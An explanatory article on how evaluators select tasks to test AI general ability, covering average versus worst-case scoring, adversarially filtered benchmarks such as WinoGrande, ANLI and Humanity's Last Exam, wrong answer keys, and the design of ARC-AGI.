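# How to choose tasks for testing whether AI systems have general cognitive abilities

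## What a test of general ability measures, and why the choice of tasks matters

Evaluators test an AI system's general ability by giving it a limited number of tasks and judging from the results how broad its competence is. Such tests matter more now that one language model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and developers discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine able to do the cognitive work that people can typically do. Evaluators cannot test a system on every task, so they have to choose. Some look for tasks that people solve and AI systems fail, while others draw a varied sample of cognitive tasks regardless of how current systems perform.

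Suppose two testers assess the same AI system, and both start with the same list of fifty kinds of cognitive task, such as summarising a story, planning a route and continuing a number series. The first tester picks ten at random. The system averages 96% and a group of adults averages 90%, so she reports that the system matches people in general cognitive ability. The second tester first spends a week looking for tasks the system does badly. He notices that it loses track of which of ten cups hides a ball when it reads a description of someone shuffling them. He writes a hundred such problems. The same adults get 97% right and the system gets 10%, the score expected from guessing. He reports that the system lacks a basic ability that nearly every adult has.

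Both testers wrote clear questions, scored them honestly and used the same adults for comparison. They differed only in how they selected their tasks.

### The terms

A task is a kind of problem with its own rules and scoring, and an item is a single question or trial within a task. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, uses the example of mazes, where finding a path through a maze is the task and each maze, with its own size and walls, is an item, or "instance". The evaluator also has to decide how often each sort of item appears, since a test full of small mazes and a test full of large ones can give the same system different scores. Burden also describes a hypothetical chess program that could beat the world champion but lost to an amateur. It is hard to say whether such a program is good at chess, because a system can be strong in some parts of a single task and weak in others.

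The task universe is the set of all tasks the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. For the two testers, it is the list of fifty tasks. For a claim about human-level intelligence, it would be something like all the cognitive work people do, which is much harder to specify. A broad sample is a set of tasks picked from a stated universe by a rule that ignores how the tested systems perform. The simplest such rule is to pick tasks at random.

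Adversarial selection means choosing tasks or items because AI systems fail them, or because the tester expects them to. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) describes adversarial tasks as ones that researchers design to be hard for language models, and likens them to the puzzles psychologists used to expose the limits of human judgement. Researchers can also make a familiar task adversarial by changing its items. In one study the paper cites, ChatGPT's performance on arithmetic problems fell by 70% when the researchers added irrelevant information to the question.

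Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can do competently, as distinct from how skilled it is at any one of them. A chess engine that no human can beat has almost no generality. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this breadth makes progress towards AGI hard to measure, whereas an evaluator interested in one specific skill can build a test around it.

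A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions, like the adults' 97% on the cups. "Human level" means little without knowing who those people were and how much practice they had. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, tells evaluators to collect a human baseline on the same tasks they give the system.

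Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Burden gives the example of a dog that takes a written intelligence test. The dog scores zero, in part because it cannot read, and its score doesn't show how intelligent it is, even if the test works well on people. The second tester's result could have the same problem. If the system misread the word "swap" in his descriptions, its 10% score would reflect that misreading rather than its ability to follow objects.

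### Average performance and worst performance

When people call a system general they may have either of two quantities in mind. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes both as formulas. In simplified notation:

average performance = the sum, over all tasks t, of p(t) × score(t)

worst-case performance = the lowest score(t) of any task t

Here score(t) is the system's expected score on task t, and p(t) is the weight of that task, with the weights adding to one. He also lists best-case performance, the highest score on any task. Few people would propose that as a measure of generality, but he points out that researchers who choose the problems for testing their own method may in effect be reporting it.

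Published definitions of generality differ on whether to judge a system by its average or its worst performance. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as expected performance across a distribution of tasks, which is an average. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), reserves its top level for a system that can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks across all domains. Taken literally, this standard would exclude a system that failed a single task, even though that failure might hardly change its average.

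Suppose the imaginary system averages 94% across all fifty tasks, weighted equally, and its lowest score is the 10% on the cups. The other 49 scores must then average about 95.7%, since (50 × 94 − 10) ÷ 49 ≈ 95.7.

The 94% average is evidence that the system will probably do well on a task drawn at random from this list, but not that it can do every task, since it scored only 10% on the cups. That low score is a good reason to keep the system away from work in which objects move out of sight, but no reason to think it bad at summarising stories. If engineers raised the cups score from 10% to 100%, the average would rise by only 1.8 points, so someone who followed only the average could easily miss both the weakness and its repair.

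The average also depends on how the tasks are weighted. In a warehouse where tracking hidden objects is half the work and the other 49 tasks share the rest, the same system averages about 53%. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, uses a bridge to illustrate how two correct averages can differ. The bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, and the long spans are dangerous. An engineer who averages over spans gets 5 metres. A walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. If the spans represent gaps in a model's knowledge, a user whose questions are spread evenly across a subject will land in the wide gaps more often than their share of the total number of gaps would suggest.

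"Jagged" is the usual word for such a profile, which *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes as strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs.

By 2020, researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, had long tested their programs on 57 games for the Atari 2600 console. The games were a plausible broad set because they were varied, interesting to people, and made by independent companies, which kept out the experimenter's own bias. In *Agent57*, Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) compared their new program with MuZero, an earlier one, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human baseline.

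| | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over 57 games | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| Games above the human baseline | 51 | 57 |
| 5th percentile of games | 0.03% | 116.67% |
| Mean with each game capped at 100% | 89.92% | 100% |

MuZero has a higher mean and median score than Agent57. Its human-normalized score was 27,469% on *Beam Rider*, but it did no better than random play on *Venture*, and in an ordinary mean a very high score on one game can offset a failure on another. Capping each game's score at the human level prevents this and puts Agent57 ahead. Agent57 is therefore the better program if "general" means "competent at every game". It beat the human baseline on all 57 games, but Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline may be well below what people can achieve.

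Some evaluators want a single number between the average and the minimum. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human cognitive tests into ten domain scores and took their plain average. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 58%, even though it scored 0% for storing long-term memories. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fourati objected that strengths should not make up for a total failure, and recomputed the result with generalised means. A generalised mean raises every score to some power, averages the results and then undoes the power. A power of 1 gives the ordinary average. Lower powers give more influence to the weak scores, and the result approaches the minimum as the power falls towards minus infinity. GPT-5 drops to 16% with the geometric mean (the limit as the power goes to 0) and to 0% with a power of −1. Fourati prefers to average over all powers from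 −1 to 1, which gives 24%.

Fourati does not recommend using the lowest score alone, because it changes only when the worst domain improves. That seems right, but the compromise is itself partly arbitrary. The formula replaces a score of zero with a tiny positive number, and if that number were a thousand times larger, GPT-5's geometric mean would double. The 58% and 24% figures come from the same ten scores and differ because of a decision about how far strengths may make up for weaknesses.

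### What each way of selecting tasks can find

A broad sample of tasks estimates the average score. If the first tester repeated her draw of ten tasks many times, her results would average 94%. But she would usually miss the lowest score, because a draw of ten from fifty leaves out the cups four times out of five. To have a 95% chance of including them, she would have to test 48 of the fifty.

Adversarial selection searches for the lowest scores. It finds them with far less effort, because the tester can follow up every hint of weakness, but its results have no weights and so cannot be averaged into an estimate for the whole universe of tasks. They also give only an upper bound on the system's lowest score. The 10% on the cups proves that the lowest score is 10% or less. A search that finds no weakness proves much less, since the next searcher might be luckier or more inventive. Legg's proposed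 test for AGI relies on such a search. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, a system would have to pass all the typical human cognitive tasks, and teams of people would then have to fail to find a weak point after months of looking.

Reporting one quantity as the other misleads readers. The first tester concluded from a high average that the system "matches people", and she made this mistake if her readers took that to mean in every respect. The second tester would make it if he called his hundred problems a test of reasoning and reported that the system scores 10% on reasoning.

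### Ability as speed of learning

The scores so far measure how well a system does a task at the moment of testing. Ability can also mean how quickly a system learns a new task, as in François Chollet's definition of intelligence. Systems with the same score can learn at very different speeds. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the human baseline on all 57 Atari games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a later program that needed 390 million. Both programs score 57 out of 57 on a count of games above the human baseline, although Agent57 needed 200 times as much experience.

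An evaluator who wants to measure how fast a system learns needs tasks that are new to it, and so can't use a game its developers have already trained it on. The evaluator must also set the amount of practice as part of the task and use the same amount for the human baseline. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes drawing representative samples from the space of all games that people have designed or might design, giving the machine the same playing time as a typical human player, and comparing how well each has learned to play. It is hard to guarantee that a game is entirely new to either, because people bring years of experience with other games, and a language model may have been trained on a guide to the game.

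### Difficult tasks and tasks selected against AI systems

A low score can also mean that the test is difficult. Hernández-Orallo notes that in the experimental sciences, a problem counts as more difficult the worse a population of test-takers does on it on average. With a different population, the ranking of problems by difficulty can reverse. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers without paper is very hard for people but trivial for a calculator.

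Suppose examiners write an advanced mathematics exam to challenge people, without trying it on a machine, and adults average 5%. An AI system that scores 10% has done badly by the examiners' standard but better than most people, so its low score is not evidence of a gap between machine and human ability.

Websites have used CAPTCHAs, which show distorted letters, to keep out automated programs. The designers of CAPTCHAs chose this task because people could read the letters and the programs of the day could not. When character recognition improved, the designers moved to worse distortions or to other tasks. Because they used only tasks that machines failed, a high failure rate among machines was not a discovery. The ARC Prize Foundation applies a similar principle to its ARC-AGI puzzles, which it says are meant to show the gap between what is easy for humans and hard for AI. *OpenAI's o3 model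 scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that ordinary people averaged 60% on the second version, while o3, then one of OpenAI's newest models, scored 3%. Later systems have scored higher.

A test can be both difficult and selected against AI systems. Benchmark designers often add harder problems once systems have solved the easy ones, which is selection by AI performance even if few people could solve the new problems either. To interpret a low score, a reader needs to know whether the designers chose the items by looking at AI results or guessing at them, and how people do on the same items. The cups items were chosen this way and people score 97% on them, while the mathematics examination items were not and people score 5%.

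## What happens to a score when tasks are chosen because AI systems fail them

Designers of AI tests began selecting items by failure mainly because their older tests had become saturated, meaning the best systems scored close to the maximum. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that leading language models answered more than 90% of questions correctly on MMLU, a popular test covering many academic subjects. A saturated test does little to show which system is better. If one system gets 970 of 1,000 items right and another gets 980, the difference could easily come from chance or a few faulty items. A third system that was far better than both could beat them by only 20 or 30 items.

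Choosing tasks that current AI systems fail brings scores down again and leaves room for improvement. It also changes what the scores mean, because the designer has used AI systems' results to decide what goes into the test.

### Three selection procedures

A designer who already has a large set of items can delete the ones that are easy for a model. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced an algorithm for this, AFLite, in *WinoGrande* (2019), which presents a large set of commonsense problems.

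1. The designers set aside a small part of the items and use it to fine-tune a language model, which means training the model further on one kind of task. For *WinoGrande* they used 6,000 of their 53,000 problems and a model called RoBERTa, and then discarded those 6,000.
2. The fine-tuned model turns each remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the item.
3. The algorithm splits the items at random into two parts. It trains a simple classifier on the embeddings and answers in one part, and the classifier then predicts the answers in the other part. The algorithm repeats this with many random splits.
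4. Each item gets a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions made for it. An item that the classifiers predicted 40 times and got right 38 times scores 0.95.
5. The algorithm deletes the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they lie above a threshold. It then returns to step 3 with what is left, and stops when too few items reach the threshold or the set has shrunk to a chosen size.

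The classifiers are deliberately simple. If a simple classifier can predict an item's answer from the item's embedding, a model may be able to answer correctly because of some accident of wording, without the ability the item is supposed to test.

Deletion can't produce items harder than the hardest ones already in the set, so other designers have people write new items meant to make a model fail. The best-known example is Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which Yixin Nie and colleagues published in 2020. In natural language inference (NLI), the test-taker reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. As Phang, Chen and colleagues describe in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), a paid online worker writes an item, a trained model answers it immediately, and the worker sees whether the model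 was right. The workers have an incentive to write items that the model gets wrong.

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds. Workers wrote items to fool BERT-Large in the first round and the stronger RoBERTa-Large in the other two. Before each round, the researchers retrained the model on older NLI data and any ANLI items already collected, so the workers had to look for weaknesses that remained after retraining. Dynabench, a platform that Douwe Kiela and colleagues presented in 2021, makes this process continuous, with people writing new items to fool current models.

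Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) uses models to screen questions that experts submit. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, collected questions from nearly 1,000 contributors in 50 countries, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. One published question is how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports.

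*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the organisers' work, sets out the screening rules. The organisers tested every question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview too. Every model had to fail a question with a short exact answer, but one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that met these rules. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve these questions, which left about 6,000 candidates. The organisers and expert reviewers approved 2,500 of them for the public exam.

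Besides using models to screen questions, the organisers encouraged contributors to change a question, for example by adding answer choices, if a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. They also removed questions that a model could answer easily once it had web search.

### The 160 tasks

Suppose that people and an AI system each solve 80% of 1,000 tasks. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the people as a single test-taker. Suppose also that the failures are independent, so that knowing which tasks people fail doesn't help to predict which ones the system fails. The tasks then divide like this:

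| | System solves | System fails |
|---|---|---|
| People solve | 640 | 160 |
| People fail | 160 | 40 |

A tester who wants tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI keeps the 160 tasks in the upper right. People score 100% on these tasks and the system scores 0%, even though the two do equally well on the full thousand. The selection rule guarantees both scores, whatever the tasks are. Another tester could keep the 160 tasks in the lower left and report from the same data that the system scores 100% and people score 0%.

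Suppose the tester gives his 160 tasks to a second system that had no part in their selection. This system also solves 80% of the thousand tasks, and its failures are independent of everyone else's, so it solves 80% of the selected tasks too, or 128. It is no better than the first system, yet it seems to have closed most of the gap with people. If its developer released it a year after the first one, readers could easily mistake the rise from 0% to 80% for a year of progress.

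Real systems learn from similar data by similar methods, so their failures probably overlap. The first system failed 200 of the 1,000 tasks. Suppose the second system also fails 200 tasks, including half of those the first system failed. If that proportion also holds for the tasks people can solve, the second system scores 50% on the selected tasks. If it fails exactly the same 200 tasks as the first system, it scores 0%.

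The people's 100% also results from selection. If their failures were slips that could have happened on any task, a new group of people would solve only 80% of the 160, and the gap between people and the first system would shrink from 100 points to 80. If the same tasks are hard for everybody, the new group would score 100%. The first system could also score above 0% on a second attempt if its failures vary from one run to the next.

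| Who takes the 160 selected tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| The people whose results the tester used | 100% |
| New people, who find the same tasks hard | 100% |
| New people, whose failures are independent | 80% |
| The system whose results the tester used | 0% |
| The same system again, if its failures are random each time | 80% |
| An equally good system with independent failures | 80% |
| An equally good system that shares half the failures | 50% |
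| An equally good system that shares all the failures | 0% |

The HLE results show a small effect of this kind. The four main screening models had failed nearly every question, apart from some multiple-choice ones, but when the organisers tested them again they scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). The organisers put this down to randomness in the models' answers and to lucky guesses. They say that the low scores are "partially by design" and that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

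AFLite has a larger effect on the comparison with people. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied it to SNLI, an older set of NLI items, in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). RoBERTa outscored people by 4.5 points on the original items (92.6% to 88.1%) but trailed them by 15.2 points on the filtered items (62.6% to 77.8%). Filtering also left RoBERTa with much less training data, but this explains only a small part of the drop, since it still scored 88.3% after training on a random selection of the same size.

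Machines appeared to have passed people at this task in the original result, but to be far behind them in the filtered one. People's scores also fell by about ten points, although the filter made no use of human results. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the filter may have removed items that were just easy, along with those that a model could get right through accidents of wording.

### Changing the model that does the filtering

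The second system in the table could score anything from 0% to 80%, depending on how many failures it shares with the first. Phang and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice by applying AFLite to four datasets, using 18 different language models as the filtering model, which they call the adversary. MNLI and SNLI contain NLI items, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The work is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to particular models, since the largest of the 18 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and researchers had to train each one separately for each task. But few other experiments have varied the adversary so systematically.

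For each adversary, the researchers filtered the test items and scored all 18 models on the remaining ones. They changed AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from training items. They trained the scored models separately from the filtering models and averaged the results over several repetitions.

Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for almost every model. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest adversary, a version of a model called DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%. Guessing among the three possible answers gives about 33%. Scores on the two multiple-choice datasets fell less. Phang and colleagues suspect that this is because the models were further from mastering those datasets, so the classifiers had fewer easy items to remove.

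The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. With strong adversaries, every model scored between about 35% and 45% on these two datasets, so a handful of items could move a model several places. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining items may be so hard that the models are mostly guessing, which would make the rankings unstable. Either way, it is hard to tell from these scores which model is best. Before filtering, the models' scores were close together near the top of the scale, and heavy filtering moved them close together near the bottom. On the two multiple-choice datasets, the better models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied there as well.

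A model did especially badly when it and the adversary came from the same pretrained model, and so shared the first and longest stage of their training. In these cases, nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to drop, and no model rose. The model under test had never seen the adversary's results, so the shared pretraining must have been enough to give the two many of the same failures. This is the lower end of the table above, where a system scores badly because it resembles the one the tester used. A company whose model screened a benchmark's items therefore starts at a disadvantage against a rival whose model did not.

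The weakest models sometimes showed the reverse, with scores on three of the datasets rising slightly as the adversary became stronger. One explanation is that weak models get some items right that strong models get wrong. A strong adversary keeps those items and deletes many of the ones strong models do better on.

Phang and colleagues found similar signs in ANLI, where people had written the items. RoBERTa-Large, the model that the writers tried to fool in the second and third rounds, scored markedly below chance (about 33%) on the items from those rounds, because the writers had collected items that it got wrong. Most of the other models scored at about chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. Phang and colleagues draw weaker conclusions about this method than about AFLite because they had only two such datasets to study, ANLI and a question-answering set called AdversarialQA.

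Five workers had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and the original designers had accepted an item if at least three agreed. Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the adversary, the more the filtered test consisted of items on which the workers had disagreed, whereas the items that AFLite deleted in its first round had consistently high agreement. They could not tell whether the disputed items were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled. They point out that such items can still be useful if the scoring accounts for the disagreement, for example by asking a model to predict how people's answers divide.

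### Wrong answer keys

Wrong answer keys do more harm in a test made of selected failures than in an ordinary one. Suppose that 5% of the answer keys in a set of 1,000 items are wrong, and that a system solves 90% of the items with correct keys. It fails 95 of those 950 items. On the 50 items with wrong keys, even a correct answer is scored as a failure, so the system could fail all 50. If it does, a designer who keeps only the 145 failed items raises the proportion of wrong keys from 5% to about 34%.

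If e is the proportion of wrong keys and a is the system's score on sound items, then

share of failures due to wrong keys = e ÷ (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, items with wrong keys make up under 10% of the items failed by a system that solves half of the sound items, and 84% of those failed by a system that solves 99% of them. Selecting tasks with a better system therefore produces a larger share of faulty items. Requiring several systems to fail each item can raise that share further. Systems with different weaknesses tend to fail different sound items, but they will all fail an item with a wrong key unless one happens to give the same wrong answer.

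Testing items on people gives some protection against wrong answer keys. A designer who keeps only items that people have solved, as the designers of the ARC-AGI puzzles do, will drop most items with wrong keys, because people who answer them correctly are marked wrong. HLE has no such check. Its questions require specialist knowledge, and the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. If 5% of the 70,000 submission attempts had wrong keys, and the models were marked wrong on all 3,500 of these, they would have made up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to the reviewers.

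Several groups have since tried to measure the real error rate. In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using human experts and an agent that searches the literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports on the audit and notes that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit found published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

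The organisers arrived at lower figures. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full, then passed disputes between the students, the question writers and themselves until they agreed. They report a final disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam and about 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The latter rose to 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

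They argue that several reviewers are necessary because one of them may know of an old paper that settles the matter. Some questions also draw on a contributor's own experiments, and a reviewer searching the literature might not realise that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are reasonable objections to counting all of FutureHouse's 29% as errors. But even 15.4% is a large proportion of an exam on which the first models scored under 10%.

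Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. The researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are also tested on the exam. Outside experts and several AI models examined each question, and a group of internal experts made the final decision. They judged 668 questions to be sound, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the corrected questions already had the right answer key and needed a change only to the explanation, which does not affect the score.

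One of the corrected questions is about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. The question asks what proportion of the proposals the main model accepts if both are the same model. The original key gave a proportion below 1, because computations on the hardware differ by tiny amounts. In theory the answer is exactly 1, so a system that gave this answer would have been marked wrong under the original key.

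Zhai and colleagues then tested recent models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer changed.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
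| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These scores date from February 2026, and newer models may do better. The highest score in the organisers' *Nature* paper is 25.3%, for GPT-5. In early 2025 Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year, but none of the models in the table had done so.

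The table also allows a rough estimate of how many questions had a fault that affected scoring. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the changed questions and 7.8 points on the whole exam. If the gain on the whole exam came entirely from the changed questions, they make up about 26% of the exam (7.8 ÷ 29.9 ≈ 0.26). The same calculation gives about 26% for four of the other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. The 26% estimate is higher than the organisers' 15.4%, but it includes questions in which Zhai and colleagues corrected only the notation or added a missing condition.

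Every model scored higher on the questions that had been corrected than on the corrected exam as a whole. We would expect this from the calculation with wrong keys, because a question with a wrong key could get into the exam even if it was easy, while a sound question had to be hard enough that the screening models failed it. The higher scores could also have arisen because Zhai and colleagues used AI models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which may have made them more likely to fix questions that models can answer.

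On the full exam, the corrections separated two models that had tied but otherwise left the order of the seven unchanged. They narrowed some of the gaps, with Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 falling from about 7 points to about 5. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 rose from the middle of the group to first place. Faulty answer keys also limit the highest possible score, so if 15% of the keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly gets about 85%. Once models begin to reach this limit, the organisers plan to move researchers to HLE-Rolling, a version that they will keep correcting and extending.

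### The case for selecting by failure

An evaluator who wants to compare strong systems still has to find harder tasks than those in saturated tests, because a task that every system solves can't distinguish one system from another.

It matters whether the designer writes new hard items or only deletes easy ones. Suppose system A solves 920 of 1,000 items and system B solves 950, and both solve the same 900 easy items. After the designer deletes those 900, A scores 20% and B scores 50%. The gap has grown from 3 percentage points to 30, but B is still ahead by the same 30 items, so the evidence that B is the better system is no stronger than before. Deletion makes the test cheaper to run and the difference easier to see. To learn more about A and B, the designer needs new items that are hard for both, which the procedures behind ANLI and HLE produce.

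Le Bras and colleagues defend filtering on different grounds, arguing that the original scores were too high because models exploited accidental patterns in the data. They have good evidence. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI with the first sentence of every pair removed. Nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both, yet the model got 72.0% of the items right. The workers who wrote the second sentences had evidently left clues to the answer in their wording. After filtering, the same kind of model scored 48.5%.

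Filtering the training data also improved RoBERTa's score on one group of items in HANS, a separate NLI test that a model fails if it assumes that sentences with similar words must agree in meaning. RoBERTa scored 28.2% on these items after training on all 550,000 original training items, 19.6% after training on 182,000 taken at random, and 46.3% after training on the 182,000 that the filter kept. So the filter had kept the more instructive training items, at least for this purpose. On several other tests, the filtered data made little difference.

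Choosing tasks that AI systems fail can also reveal weaknesses that many systems share. Suppose five systems each solve 80% of 1,000 tasks. If their failures were independent, the expected number of tasks that all five fail would be only 0.32 (1,000 × 0.2⁵). An evaluator who found 50 such tasks would know that the failures had a common cause. The cause could be a gap in the training data of all five systems, a limit of the method developers use to build them, or errors in the answer key, which the evaluator has to rule out first.

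In HLE's early results, most of the questions that got past the screening models were also hard for other models of the time, which points to a common cause of this sort. About 19% of the attempts got past the screening models. If six equally good models had failed independently, each would have had to fail about 76% of the attempts to let 19% through (0.76⁶ ≈ 0.19). A seventh model of similar ability should then have solved about 24% of the questions that got through. Grok 2, which took no part in the screening, solved 3.0%. The estimate is crude, because contributors could revise a question and try again, and because only four models screened the questions with images. Wrong answer keys don't explain the difference. If a quarter of the questions were faulty and the seventh model failed all of those, it should still have scored about 18%.

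Selecting tasks this way can explain only a little of the rise in HLE scores since then. In the example with 160 tasks, a new system could go from 0% to 80% without being any better than the old one, but on HLE, models outside the screening group started almost as low as those inside it. The highest score of any model in the preprint by Phan and colleagues was 13.4%, by o3-mini on the text-only questions. Gemini 3 Pro's 40.4% on text-only questions must therefore come mostly from real improvement or from training on the questions, which have been public since early 2025. Such training is possible for models released after that date, so the organisers list them separately. They also keep a private set of questions that they can use to check for it.

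Designers can reduce the distortions and still select items that AI systems fail. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that selected its items, and suggest filtering with several models so that no single model's score is lowered the most. They add that this would cost more and would still favour items on which people disagree. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that future filters take account of human performance, so that the test does not become harder for people too. A designer who records each item's chance of passing the filter can later weight the results to estimate performance on the original set, although weighting can't recover items that had no chance of passing.

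## ARC-AGI: tasks chosen because people can do them and AI systems cannot

HLE consists of questions that AI systems failed, whether or not most people could answer them. ARC-AGI is also meant to contain tasks that AI systems fail, but it includes only tasks that people have solved. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he founded with Mike Knoop, released the second in March 2025 and the third in March 2026.

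### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected that researchers were judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, such as chess. Developers can produce that skill by building knowledge of the task into the system, or by training it on so many examples that it rarely meets an unfamiliar situation. Either way, the system's skill is weak evidence of how it would handle a different task. A person's skill is better evidence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would also help her learn other things. A chess program can play well without such abilities if its programmers built in their own knowledge of the game.

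He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems reach the same level at a task, the more intelligent one started with less knowledge of it and needed less practice. His formal definition also accounts for the range of tasks the system can learn and how much they differ from anything it has practised.

Under this definition, a task should be new to the test-taker and come with few examples, because a system given a lot of data could make up for slow learning. It should also require only knowledge that every test-taker has. For this shared knowledge, Chollet chose what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic understanding of the world that people seem to have almost from birth. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that a shape can enclose a space, and that some things pursue goals. ARC-AGI tasks avoid language and general knowledge.

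### A grid puzzle and a game without instructions

The first two versions consist of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The solver sees a few pairs of grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then apply that rule to a new grid, producing the result cell by cell.

Suppose the first grid of the first pair shows blue outlines on a black background. In the second grid, the large outlines are filled with red and a small one is still empty. The solver might guess that the rule is to fill large shapes. But in the next pair, a small outline gets filled and a large one with a gap in its edge doesn't. The rule must be to fill closed shapes. The new grid might contain one closed shape inside another, which none of the examples showed, so the solver has to decide how the rule applies. According to the foundation's paper on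 the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games, which the designers call environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has several levels, and the player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning.

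One of the public games is called s5i5. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes notes that Astra made while playing it. According to the notes, clicking one spot shortens a part of one colour, clicking a second lengthens a part of another colour, and clicking a third rotates something. On the eighth level, Astra was planning sequences in which it extended one part to length 3, shortened another to length 2 and then shortened the first to length 1. A new player has to guess what the controls do by clicking and seeing what changes, and work out which arrangement ends the level. Four of the eleven people who tried s5i5 in ARC Prize's tests finished it.

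### What "humans solve 100%" means

Each version was tested on people in a different way. Chollet wrote the first version's roughly 1,000 tasks himself. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks and together solved all of them. An independent study, cited in the online post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, recruited 1,729 people online, who averaged 76% on the public training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks.

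For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested just over 400 members of the public in person and kept a task only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. On average, nine or ten people tried each task. So "100%" means that every task had at least two solvers, not that anyone solved them all. Some tasks ask for more than one output grid, and a person who got one of them right counted as a solver.

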